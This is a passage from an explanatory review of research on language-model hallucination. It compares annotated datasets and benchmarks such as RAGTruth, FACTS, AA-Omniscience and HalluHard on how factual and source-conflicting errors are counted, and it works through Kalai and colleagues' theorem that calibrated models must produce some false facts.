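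Annotators also checked the hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and Google. They judged about one in ten of the BertS2S summaries with extrinsic hallucinations to be true, and about one in thirty of those from PtGen. Most of the others were therefore both input-conflicting and fact-conflicting.

A follow-up, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), covers 800 more summaries of BBC articles. Its annotators labelled whether added names and other details were true, but the researchers discarded the intrinsic hallucinations, so the data cannot give a second estimate of the ratio.

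### Answers based on supplied documents

The largest count of errors judged against a source text comes from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*. They collected 17,790 responses from six 2023 models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) on three tasks. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarised news, and wrote overviews of restaurants or bars from a table of data and customer reviews.

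Two annotators read each response, and a third reviewed it if they differed considerably. The first two agreed 91.8 per cent of the time when judging whole responses and 78.8 per cent when judging exact passages. The annotators found 14,289 hallucinated passages, and 43.1 per cent of responses had at least one.

The scheme separates conflicts with the source from "baseless" information that the source does not support. For example, one model wrote that a team had airlifted 500 injured people to Kathmandu, which is a conflict because most had gone by road, according to the source. Another gave a restaurant's happy hour as 4 pm to 7 pm, which is baseless because the review praised the happy hour without giving a time.

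Baseless information was more common, especially in question answering. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) counts the hallucinated characters in RAGTruth responses. By that count, baseless information makes up 93 per cent of the hallucinated text in question answering and 66 per cent in summarisation. Counting characters gives more weight to additions, however, since a wrong year may take up four characters and an invented sentence a hundred.

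Some of these hallucinations may not be errors. Annotators noted that 13.5 per cent of the marked passages might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. In question answering, the figure was 29 per cent. Another 11.5 per cent came from empty fields in the restaurant data. Niu and colleagues did not accept an empty field as "no", so if the field for outdoor seating was empty and a model wrote that there was none, annotators marked this as baseless. This rule accounted for 209 of GPT-4's 354 hallucinations in the overviews.

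Annotators also miss errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original labels with a refined set. The two disagree on 1,546 responses, and in 676 of these the original annotators had marked nothing. The refined set adds 3,540 passages, a quarter of the original total. About 39 per cent of the additions are unsupported generalisations, and 25 per cent are errors of number or logic. In one, the response gave the number of people affected by an illness as "100 passengers and 5 crew", when the source gave 95 passengers and 5 crew. Conflicts like this are easy to overlook because most of the words and numbers match the source.

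Automatic detectors can have the same weakness. The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* found 76 per cent of the text in evident baseless passages but only 16 per cent in evident conflicts. If the responses contained equal amounts of both, a researcher using this detector would report that 83 per cent of the hallucinated text was baseless. Anyone who replaces annotators with a detector therefore needs to know how well it finds each type, as well as its overall accuracy.

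RAGTruth is still used even though the models it covers are old. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, describes it as the only public benchmark of its kind with human labels precise enough to test detection token by token.

### Questions without a source text

In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) gave 200 information-seeking prompts, without accompanying documents, to ChatGPT and the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Two students annotated each of the 600 answers. They agreed 75.1 per cent of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 60.3 per cent of the time on the exact type of error. Between 60 and 70 per cent of each model's answers contained at least one hallucination.

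The scheme has six types of error. Entity errors, in which changing one name, date or similar detail would make the sentence true, made up 48.3 per cent of the total. Sentences that were wrong as a whole made up 18.1 per cent, and invented things, such as a "famous airplane kick" by the footballer Lionel Messi, made up 14.1 per cent. The other three types are wrong relations, subjective claims such as "Lionel Messi is the best soccer player in the world", and claims that nobody can verify.

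All six types are factual errors in the broad sense that includes unverifiable claims. Mishra and colleagues define hallucinations as factual errors or unverified statements, and exclude mistakes of common sense, arithmetic and logic, so all hallucinations are factual by definition. The scheme is reasonable for their purpose, which was to build a tool that corrects facts, but it can only be used to compare how common different kinds of factual error are.

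Even this depends on how the scheme treats unverifiable material. Invented, subjective and unverifiable statements make up 34 per cent of ChatGPT's errors and 22 per cent of Llama 2 70B's. If the scheme had counted only statements that the evidence contradicts, ChatGPT would have had about a third fewer errors.

HaluEval 2.0, a benchmark from *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), has the same restriction. Annotators sorted the statements in ChatGPT's answers to 1,000 questions into six types of factual hallucination, including outdated and incomplete answers. The researchers also used GPT-4 to split answers into statements and judge each one. Its judgements matched the annotators' between 91.5 and 94.7 per cent of the time, depending on the subject, so it is fairly reliable. But this method counts only statements labelled false, while the annotators also had a category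 for unverifiable ones.

Li and colleagues justify studying only factual hallucination by calling it "one of the primary" sources of error. They cite surveys by Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, but neither survey gives a count. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) make a similar assumption in *HAD* when they set the proportions of error types in their data. Their eleven types cover both faithfulness and factuality, as a fair count must, but the errors are artificial. GPT-4o inserted them into correct text, and the researchers chose how many of each type to use. They used about 9,000 examples of each factual type, 5,000 of each type of conflict with the input and 2,500 of each remaining type, which makes factual errors roughly 59 per cent of the total. Xu and colleagues write that the proportions partly reflect how often the types occur "in real scenarios", but cite no count for this.

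*C-FAITH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a more recent benchmark, measures how often models fail on different kinds of factual question. The researchers had a language model write questions from 1,399 Chinese reference documents, with correct answers and plausible wrong ones. They labelled each question with the type of error it was meant to provoke, and annotators judged 94 per cent of a sample of 300 labels to be correct. They then tested 16 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4o as the judge.

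When GPT-4o had to write its own answers to C-FAITH's questions, it was wrong on 36 per cent of those about times and places and 32 per cent of those about entities, but only 13 per cent of those about attributes, such as what something is made of. These rates are more useful than shares of all errors because they account for how often the model faced each kind of question. But each error is classified by the type of question, so if a model is asked when a battle took place and invents a different battle, that still counts as an error of time and place. The rates for false relations and false references probably rest on only about 30 questions each, since nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 1/33 or 1/30. C-FAITH also has no category for answers that contradict a document.

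### Requests from real users

Test questions may not resemble what people ask. HaluEval 2.0, for example, keeps only questions to which ChatGPT gave dissimilar answers on three attempts. Li and colleagues warn that their rates may be well above those in ordinary use, and Bang and colleagues make the same criticism.

For *HaluEval-Wild*, Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) started instead from about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. They trained a classifier to find difficult requests, treating replies with phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" as a sign of difficulty. They then kept only requests on which Alpaca, a weak early model, hallucinated, until they had 100 in each of five categories.

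The categories describe the requests: information the model cannot have, complex reasoning, inappropriate content, images or sound, and confused questions. Because each category has exactly 100 requests, the benchmark cannot show which category is most common in practice. GPT-4 judged the answers against reference answers. On a sample of 20 requests, its verdicts matched the experts' for 17 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers and 14 of GPT-4-Turbo's, so the verdicts are a weak basis for comparing models.

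Still, the results suggest that a purely factual scheme leaves out some kinds of failure. GPT-4-Turbo failed on 33 per cent of the complex reasoning requests and on 14 per cent of those for unavailable information. The reasoning category includes mathematics and programming. Mishra and colleagues would not have counted most failures of this kind, since a faulty program, for example, is not a false statement about the world. Zhu and colleagues use the word "hallucination" more broadly, and their examples include a feeble joke that a model told when a user asked for one about women.

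### Claims, responses and opportunities

Studies that use the same labels can still count errors per claim, per response or as a share of all errors. HaluEval 2.0 gives the first two for the same answers. On general-knowledge questions, 47 per cent of ChatGPT's responses contained a false claim, against 45 per cent for the older text-davinci-002. But on average only 13 per cent of the claims in a ChatGPT response were false, against 26 per cent for the older model. Li and colleagues note that some models write shorter responses with fewer facts, which gives them fewer chances to make an error. The rate per claim is probably more useful to someone who wants one fact, and the rate per response to someone who plans to rely on the whole answer.

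In the study by Mishra and colleagues, entity errors made up 56 per cent of the errors by the 70B version of Llama 2 and 43 per cent of ChatGPT's. These shares don't show how often either model gets a name wrong, because a model's share of entity errors also rises when it makes fewer errors of other types.

The number of opportunities for each type of error matters most when comparing factual errors with errors against a source. A model can't contradict a source text if the prompt doesn't include one. If most prompts in a sample lack a source text, factual errors may be in the majority even when the model handles documents badly.

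In an invented example, an assistant answers 1,000 requests and makes five claims in each answer. Each error gets one label. When there is no document, 6 per cent of the assistant's claims are factually wrong. When the user supplies a document, 12 per cent of its claims contradict the document or lack support in it.

| Requests without / with a document | Unverifiable claims counted? | Factual errors | Errors against the source | Factual share |
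|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | No | 270 | 60 | 82% |
| 500 / 500 | No | 150 | 300 | 33% |
| 500 / 500 | Yes, as factual errors | 350 | 300 | 54% |

In the top row, factual errors are a large majority, although a claim is twice as likely to be wrong when the assistant works from a document. When users supply documents half the time, the share of factual errors falls to a third, even though the model is the same. In the last row, another 8 per cent of the claims made without a document are assumed to be unverifiable. Counting these as factual errors, as the definition in the survey by Zhang and colleagues requires, adds 200 errors to the factual class. Factual errors become the majority again only because of how the class is defined.

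### The same models in two studies

Mishra and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, and so did Niu and colleagues. This overlap is the closest these annotated datasets come to a real comparison. The table shows the share of responses with at least one hallucination. The figures for responses written without a document come from Mishra and colleagues, and the others are calculated from Niu and colleagues' counts.

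| Model | Questions, no document | Questions with passages | News summaries | Business overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| Llama 2 7B | 70% | 52% | 46% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 65% | 32% | 22% | 84% |

These results are some evidence that factual errors are more common. All three models hallucinated more often when answering without a document than when answering from passages or summarising news, and for GPT-3.5 the difference is very large. But both Llama models hallucinated most often in the business overviews, where the errors are departures from the source.

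The comparison is also rough. Mishra and colleagues chose many of their prompts because answering them required detailed knowledge, while Niu and colleagues chose everyday questions and told the models to rely strictly on the passages. The two teams used different definitions and different versions of GPT-3.5, and the models' answers may have differed in length. Niu and colleagues also ran a compressed version of Llama 2 70B.

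When models work from a supplied document, the counts support only the conclusion that unsupported additions outnumber contradictions. This holds for both the summarisation systems of 2020 and the chat models of 2023, but the ratio ranges from about 2:1 to 12:1 depending on the task and the unit counted. When models answer questions without a document, wrong names, dates and similar details are the largest group of factual errors in the study by Mishra and colleagues.

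Almost none of these studies count cases where a model contradicts its own earlier statements. Maynez and colleagues did record incoherence, which all three annotators found in 10 to 20 per cent of the systems' summaries, but they treated it as a fault of language rather than a hallucination. Their figure is also a poor substitute for a count of self-contradictions, because a one-sentence summary gives a system much less chance to contradict itself than a long conversation does.

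None of these studies takes a representative sample of real requests, including any documents users supplied, and checks each claim in the outputs against those documents, the earlier conversation and real-world facts. Such a study would need to allow several labels per claim and report how many claims could have gone wrong in each way. The most common type would still depend on what users ask for, so it could differ between a company whose customers mostly summarise contracts and one whose customers mostly ask about history.

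## Tests that score the same models with and without a source text

A benchmark can control how often a model has a document to work from, which varies in ordinary use. Several recent benchmarks test the same models on tasks with and without a document, or on the same questions with and without web search. Most models score higher when they have a document. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers chose the questions, and for some models, which score is higher depends on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure.

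### How FACTS is built and judged

The broadest of these benchmarks is FACTS, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025 with results for 15 models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its four parts, one about images and three about text (Grounding, Parametric and Search). Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, runs the tests and keeps some questions private so that developers can't tune their models to them.

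In Grounding, the model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request about it, and an instruction to use nothing else. Contractors wrote the prompts and avoided tasks that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or creative writing. In one prompt, the document is about robots that clean skyscraper windows, and the request is to explain how they work and what will happen to the people who do the job now. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then judge each response and fail it if the prompt doesn't support every claim. They also fail responses too vague to help, such as a summary of the pros and cons of wind energy that mentions only "some challenges". The score averages the two judges' verdicts.

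Parametric consists of 2,104 short questions that the model must answer from memory. One asks who played the harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*, and another asks for the boiling point of triphosgene. The researchers started from questions that interested many users and picked the least common topics among them. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web for the answers, and the researchers kept questions whose answers Wikipedia supported. They then tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on these questions and discarded every question that any of the five got right. Three annotators checked each remaining question and answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the models' answers as correct, incorrect, not attempted, or unknown if it cannot decide.

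For Search, all models use the same search engine to answer 1,884 questions, many of which require several facts. For example, one requires adding the birth years of three Olympic boxers. The researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. In one subset, they also removed questions that Gemini could answer with ordinary search tools.

The Grounding judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters, who accepted 252 of 320 responses and rejected 68. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly failed 33 of the 68 bad responses and wrongly failed 42 of the good ones. GPT-5 correctly failed 46 and wrongly failed 69. Passing every response would have matched the raters more often than either judge did, but it would have caught none of the bad ones. Cheng and colleagues chose this pair because it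 did best on a measure that gives good and bad responses equal weight. On average, the two judges failed 30 per cent of the responses, while the raters failed 21 per cent. Grounding scores could therefore be several points too low, and the error may differ between models.

Parametric has a different weakness, because it uses Gemini 2.5 Pro both to find candidate answers and to grade. Gemini 3 Pro leads that part by 13 points. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers used a mixed panel of Gemini, o3 and Grok 4 as graders, so biased grading is an unlikely explanation for the lead. That check doesn't rule out an advantage from the choice of questions.

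### Scores with a document and from memory

The table gives FACTS scores for seven of the 15 models. The last column is what remains of the Parametric questions after subtracting correct answers and abstentions, so it may include a few answers the grader could not judge.

| Model | Grounding, accurate | Search, correct | Parametric, correct | Parametric, abstained | Parametric, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
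| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% | 63.2% | 1.9% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% | 55.8% | 13.3% | 31% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% | 57.1% | 1.9% | 41% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 73.2% | 30.6% | 14.0% | 55% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1% | 66.3% | 20.4% | 45.1% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 67.9% | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16% |

Eleven of the 15 models scored higher on Grounding than on Parametric, with Claude 4.5 Opus scoring twice as high. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, o3 and GPT-4.1. This seems to support the claim that factual errors are the most common type, since most models failed more often when they had to rely on memory.

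These scores, however, are weak evidence of how often either type of error occurs in ordinary use. The Parametric questions were limited to ones that five other models all got wrong, and Cheng and colleagues describe no such filter for the Grounding prompts. Filtering this way can greatly lower a score. Suppose a model correctly answers 95 of 100 questions that users ask, and a filter removes 90 of those 95. Its score falls from 95 per cent to 50 per cent (5 of 10), although the model has not changed.

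The two parts also count different things. A Parametric answer contains one fact, while a Grounding response may contain dozens of claims, and a single unsupported claim can fail the whole response. If a response makes 20 claims and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of lacking support, about a third of responses will fail. A model can therefore score 67 on Grounding even if it is very rarely wrong about any particular point in a document.

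FACTS does not count abstentions as correct. GPT-5 mini has the second-lowest Parametric score of the 15 models, but it declined to answer two thirds of the questions and was wrong on only 16 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, which has the highest score, was wrong on 22 per cent. GPT-5 mini also failed 42 per cent of the Grounding prompts, so it looks much worse without a document than with one when correct answers are counted, but much better when false answers are counted. The choice of measure matters less for Claude 4.5 Opus, which answered most of the questions and was wrong on 55 per cent of the full set.

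With a search engine, Opus answered 73 per cent of the Search questions correctly, abstained on 17 per cent and got about 10 per cent wrong. Gemini 3 Pro was correct more often but also wrong slightly more often, on about 12 per cent. The two sets of questions differ, so the fall in Opus's error rate from 55 to 10 per cent does not measure how much search helps. But it does make it hard to describe Opus as simply prone to factual errors.

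FACTS gives better evidence on the related question of whether working from a document and recalling facts are the same ability. o3 recalled facts well but scored only 36 on Grounding, while GPT-5 mini did the reverse. Across all 15 models, the correlation between Grounding and Parametric scores is about 0.33, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. This correlation is weak, and with so few models, several from the same families, it could be due to chance. If a single tendency to hallucinate caused both kinds of error, the correlation would probably be higher, although errors by the Grounding judges and differences in abstention rates also weaken it.

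Newer models score slightly higher. According to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, GPT-5.2 led Grounding in March 2026 with 76.2 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Parametric with 78.9 and Search with 85.6. As in December, the best score from memory (Parametric) was higher than the best score with a document (Grounding).

### Wrong answers, abstentions and the hallucination rate

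A benchmark that reports wrong answers separately from abstentions avoids part of this problem. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports them separately for questions without a source text. The first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and then filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The tested model has no tools and is told to admit when it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

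A grading model sorts the answers into four classes. For instance, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in a particular unit, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues calculate two main figures from these classes:

- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.
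- Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining doesn't change it. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, keeps both definitions. Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) leads it with 79 per cent accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the model was wrong on about 12 per cent of all questions. It did not answer 21 per cent correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12 divided by 21, or about 57 per cent. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 63 per cent.

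The table compares this result with three from the first version. Jackson and colleagues published the accuracies, two of the hallucination rates and one of the net scores. The other figures follow from the formulas.

| Model | Benchmark version | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
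| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score of the 36 models in the first test. Fable took a version from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that were too easy. It gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as Opus, but its hallucination rate is higher. The rate covers only the questions a model can't answer, and these become fewer as the model learns more. Saying that the most knowledgeable model on the board "hallucinates 57 per cent of the time" would therefore badly mislead readers about how often its answers are wrong.

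The lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard is 4 per cent, for Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium), and the small model LFM3-1.7B has 8 per cent. A model's share of wrong answers across all questions can't exceed its hallucination rate, so these two models answered at most about 4 and 8 per cent of the questions wrongly, fewer than Fable did. But a model can have a low rate and still answer very few questions correctly. A model that got 5 per cent of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 8 per cent would get 7.6 per cent wrong, for a net score of about −3. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

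Under the net score, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth out of 36 in the first test, an oddity the paper acknowledges. It suggests that a later version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full one. The right penalty depends on the use. In a product that runs a web search whenever the model abstains, "I don't know" delays the answer by a few seconds, while a false answer about a drug dose could do much more harm.

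Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the company's overall ranking of models. Developers who care about the ranking so have some reason to train models to abstain, which most accuracy tests do not give them.

### The same questions with and without search

FACTS uses different questions for each part, which partly explains why a model's scores differ between parts. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) instead tests two models on the same questions with and without web search. The benchmark has 950 opening questions on law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation.

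The models must cite a source for each factual claim. Fan and colleagues adopt the HalluLens view that hallucination means a lack of support in the training data or the prompt. They can't inspect the training data, so they check the citations. An automated judge picks out individual claims, looks for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim is a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support what the model attributes to it. In one example, a model cites the paper that introduced the SimpleQA benchmark but describes its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

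For programming, the judge flags any response that contains an invented package, import or function. The first three rows of the table therefore show percentages of claims, while the fourth shows percentages of responses, and the average mixes the two.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
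| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average for Opus and cut it by about 30 per cent for GPT-5.2. But with search, Opus did slightly worse at programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse at law.

Search also changed the mix of errors. On the research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell by roughly four fifths, from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent for Opus and from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent for GPT-5.2. The share of claims not supported by their source started much higher and fell proportionally less, from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent for Opus and from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. Even without search, the models misreported real papers more often than they cited faulty references, and with search, misreporting makes up a still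 larger share of the remaining errors.

Search probably turns some fact-conflicting errors into input-conflicting ones. However, Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model that had seen only a title and an abstract, and filled in the rest from memory, was adding to the text in its prompt rather than contradicting it. LLaMA did the same when it named a temple that the paragraphs about Steve Jobs did not mention.

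The benchmark also counts a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, which raises the rates. Opus's rate of 84 per cent therefore does not mean that 84 per cent of its claims about research were false. On a sample of more than 120 claims, the judge's verdicts on whether the source supported the content matched the human consensus 87.9 per cent of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time.

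The choice of questions makes an even larger difference. Fan and colleagues deliberately looked for rare information for HalluHard, and half of their research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. They contrast it with LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, on which the GPT-5 family's hallucination rates can be as low as 1 per cent without web browsing. GPT-5 averages 72 per cent on HalluHard, but neither figure is the "real" rate of factual error.

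More reasoning lowered the hallucination rate on the legal questions for GPT-5.2 but not for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4 per cent with no reasoning, 28.8 at low effort, 33.5 at medium and 25.7 at high. Opus 4.5's stayed between 44 and 47 per cent at every setting. Models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more references, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

### Errors that carry over between turns

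HalluHard is one of the few benchmarks with conversations long enough for a model to build on its own mistakes. In the three subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that each new answer depends on the whole conversation so far, including any false citations. In programming, the rate fell because the follow-up questions tended to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

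When a model repeats a false citation, it agrees with its earlier statement but conflicts with the facts, so a count by type would record several factual errors and no self-contradiction. If the model had instead corrected itself in the second turn without comment, its true statement would have counted as a context-conflicting error. Consistency can therefore increase the number of factual errors, and a longer conversation does not necessarily contain more contradictions. HalluHard does not count contradictions between turns, so it can't show how common they are.

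### Obscure facts, invented facts and artificial worlds

Fan and colleagues ran a separate test of when models abstain. They used the same templates to write 350 short questions about invented artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries. Models hallucinated more about the real items and were more likely to abstain on the invented ones.

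Their explanation is that an obscure real title has often left some traces in the training data, which give a guess a chance of being right, while an invented title has left no consistent trace. They note that Bang and colleagues had observed something similar in HalluLens, where models had enough knowledge to recognise entities that did not exist. If so, the hardest questions for a model would be those it has partial knowledge about, and tests with invented entities may underestimate how often models make things up about real people and papers.

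These benchmarks all have trouble distinguishing errors caused by missing knowledge from errors in using information the model has. *HalluWorld* (2026), the companion benchmark by Liu and colleagues, avoids this problem by using artificial worlds. Models make few errors about what they can directly observe in such a world, but more when they have to remember an earlier state or predict what will happen next.

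One part of the benchmark uses worlds laid out on a grid. Its hard subset contains 12 combinations of a level and a way of writing the grid as text, chosen because at least five models hallucinated on 20 per cent or more of the questions. o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate on this subset, at 15.5 per cent, followed by o3-mini at 17.0 and GPT-5.5 at 17.1. o3's rate ranged from 0 to 31 per cent across the 12 combinations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning reached 56 per cent on one of them. Extended reasoning lowered the averages of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by only about two percentage points.

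These errors do not fit easily under either heading in the dispute about factual errors. A model that loses track of an object on a grid has not learned a false fact from the web or failed to learn an obscure one, and it may not have misread its prompt either. Fan and colleagues would exclude some such failures from hallucination because they treat faulty reasoning as a separate problem, while Liu and colleagues count any false claim about the reference world. A survey that used Fan and colleagues' definition would report a larger share of factual errors than one that used Liu and colleagues', even if the outputs were identical.

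## Mathematical results on why models state false facts

Even a base model trained only on true statements should produce some false ones. Kalai and colleagues proved a version of this in 2025. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps the main theorems and adds an experiment on grading. In these proofs, a hallucination is a plausible output outside a fixed set of valid ones, which normally includes "I don't know".

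No proof that language models must make factual errors can cover every model. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that recites random documents from an error-free corpus. But both are poor models of language, because their probabilities do not match those of real text. A model that matched the probabilities of real text perfectly would also avoid errors, but training it would take a prohibitive amount of data. The theorem therefore includes a term for how well calibrated the model is.

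### Generating answers and checking them

Kalai and colleagues compare generating an answer with deciding whether a given answer is valid, which looks easier. They call the second task the "Is-It-Valid" problem. Half of its test examples are valid answers drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors.

A language model can do this task without further training. It computes the probability of the given answer, and a simple rule labels the answer valid if that probability is above 1/K. Here K is the number of plausible wrong answers to a prompt, or the smallest such number if prompts differ. For birthdays written as a day and month, K is 364. The theorem states that

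err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − k/K − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test examples that the rule labels wrongly.
- k is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers above the threshold and the share of real text that those answers make up.

The factor of 2 comes from the rule's two kinds of mistake, the first of which is accepting a wrong answer. Half of the test consists of errors, spread over at least K wrong answers per prompt, so each wrong answer has a weight of at most 1/(2K). The rule accepts an answer only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/K, so the probability of generating an accepted wrong answer is at least twice that answer's weight in the test.

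The second mistake is to reject a valid answer. Suppose the rejected valid answers make up 20 per cent of real text, and so 10 per cent of the test. If δ is zero, the model also gives 20 per cent of its probability to answers below the threshold. Little of that 20 per cent can go to valid answers, because each prompt has at most k of them and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/K. Nearly all of it must go to errors, so the error rate is again about twice the mistake's share of the test.

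The term k/K is small when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about 0.5 per cent. For a true-or-false question that also allows "I don't know", the term is 2/1, so the bound falls below zero and gives no information. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions that don't allow "I don't know".

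The table applies the formula to three imaginary models asked for the birthdays of people who never appeared in their training data. It assumes that real text always gives a date.

| Model's output for an unseen person | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every date equally likely | 100% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| One random date, with certainty | 100% | 99.7% | None | 99.7% |
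| Always "I don't know" | 100% | 100% | None | 0% |

The last two models are both badly calibrated, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for either, and one is almost always wrong while the other never is. A model has to be miscalibrated to avoid these errors, but miscalibration can also make it more confident without making it wrong less often.

### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

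Pretraining minimises the loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training text. Suppose a model gives 60 per cent of its probability to answers above the threshold, but those answers make up 50 per cent of real text, so δ is 0.1. One could multiply the probabilities of these answers by a number s, then rescale all probabilities to add up to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is δ. Lowering s slightly below 1 would therefore reduce the loss.

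The same argument also applies if the model gives these answers too little probability. As long as δ is not zero, a simple adjustment would improve the model, so training has not reached a minimum. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, at least approximately.

A small δ is a weak requirement because it concerns only one threshold, while standard measures of calibration cover every level of confidence. There is also some direct evidence from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which showed that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, reprint these results but point out that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration when generating text.

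### Facts without a pattern

The general bound is useful only if one knows how often the rule mislabels answers. Kalai and colleagues work out this rate for what they call arbitrary facts, where each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other prompts. Birthdays are close to this, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's.

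If the training data never answers a prompt, the trained model cannot depend on the correct answer. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) therefore treats the correct answer as if it were drawn after training. Whatever the model's probabilities are, the labelling rule is then wrong at least 50 per cent of the time on average on these prompts. Doubling this gives 100 per cent, so the model's error rate is at least roughly the probability that a prompt is a question the training data never answered.

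Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often questions missing from the data will come up, even though the missing questions can't be counted. I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The estimate is the number of items that appear exactly once in a sample, divided by the sample size. It works because an observation taken out of the sample would be new to someone who had seen only the rest if its item appeared just once in the full sample, and not otherwise. The share of such observations is therefore a good estimate of how often the next one will be new.

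Kalai and colleagues apply this to prompts. Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts answered exactly once in the training data divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

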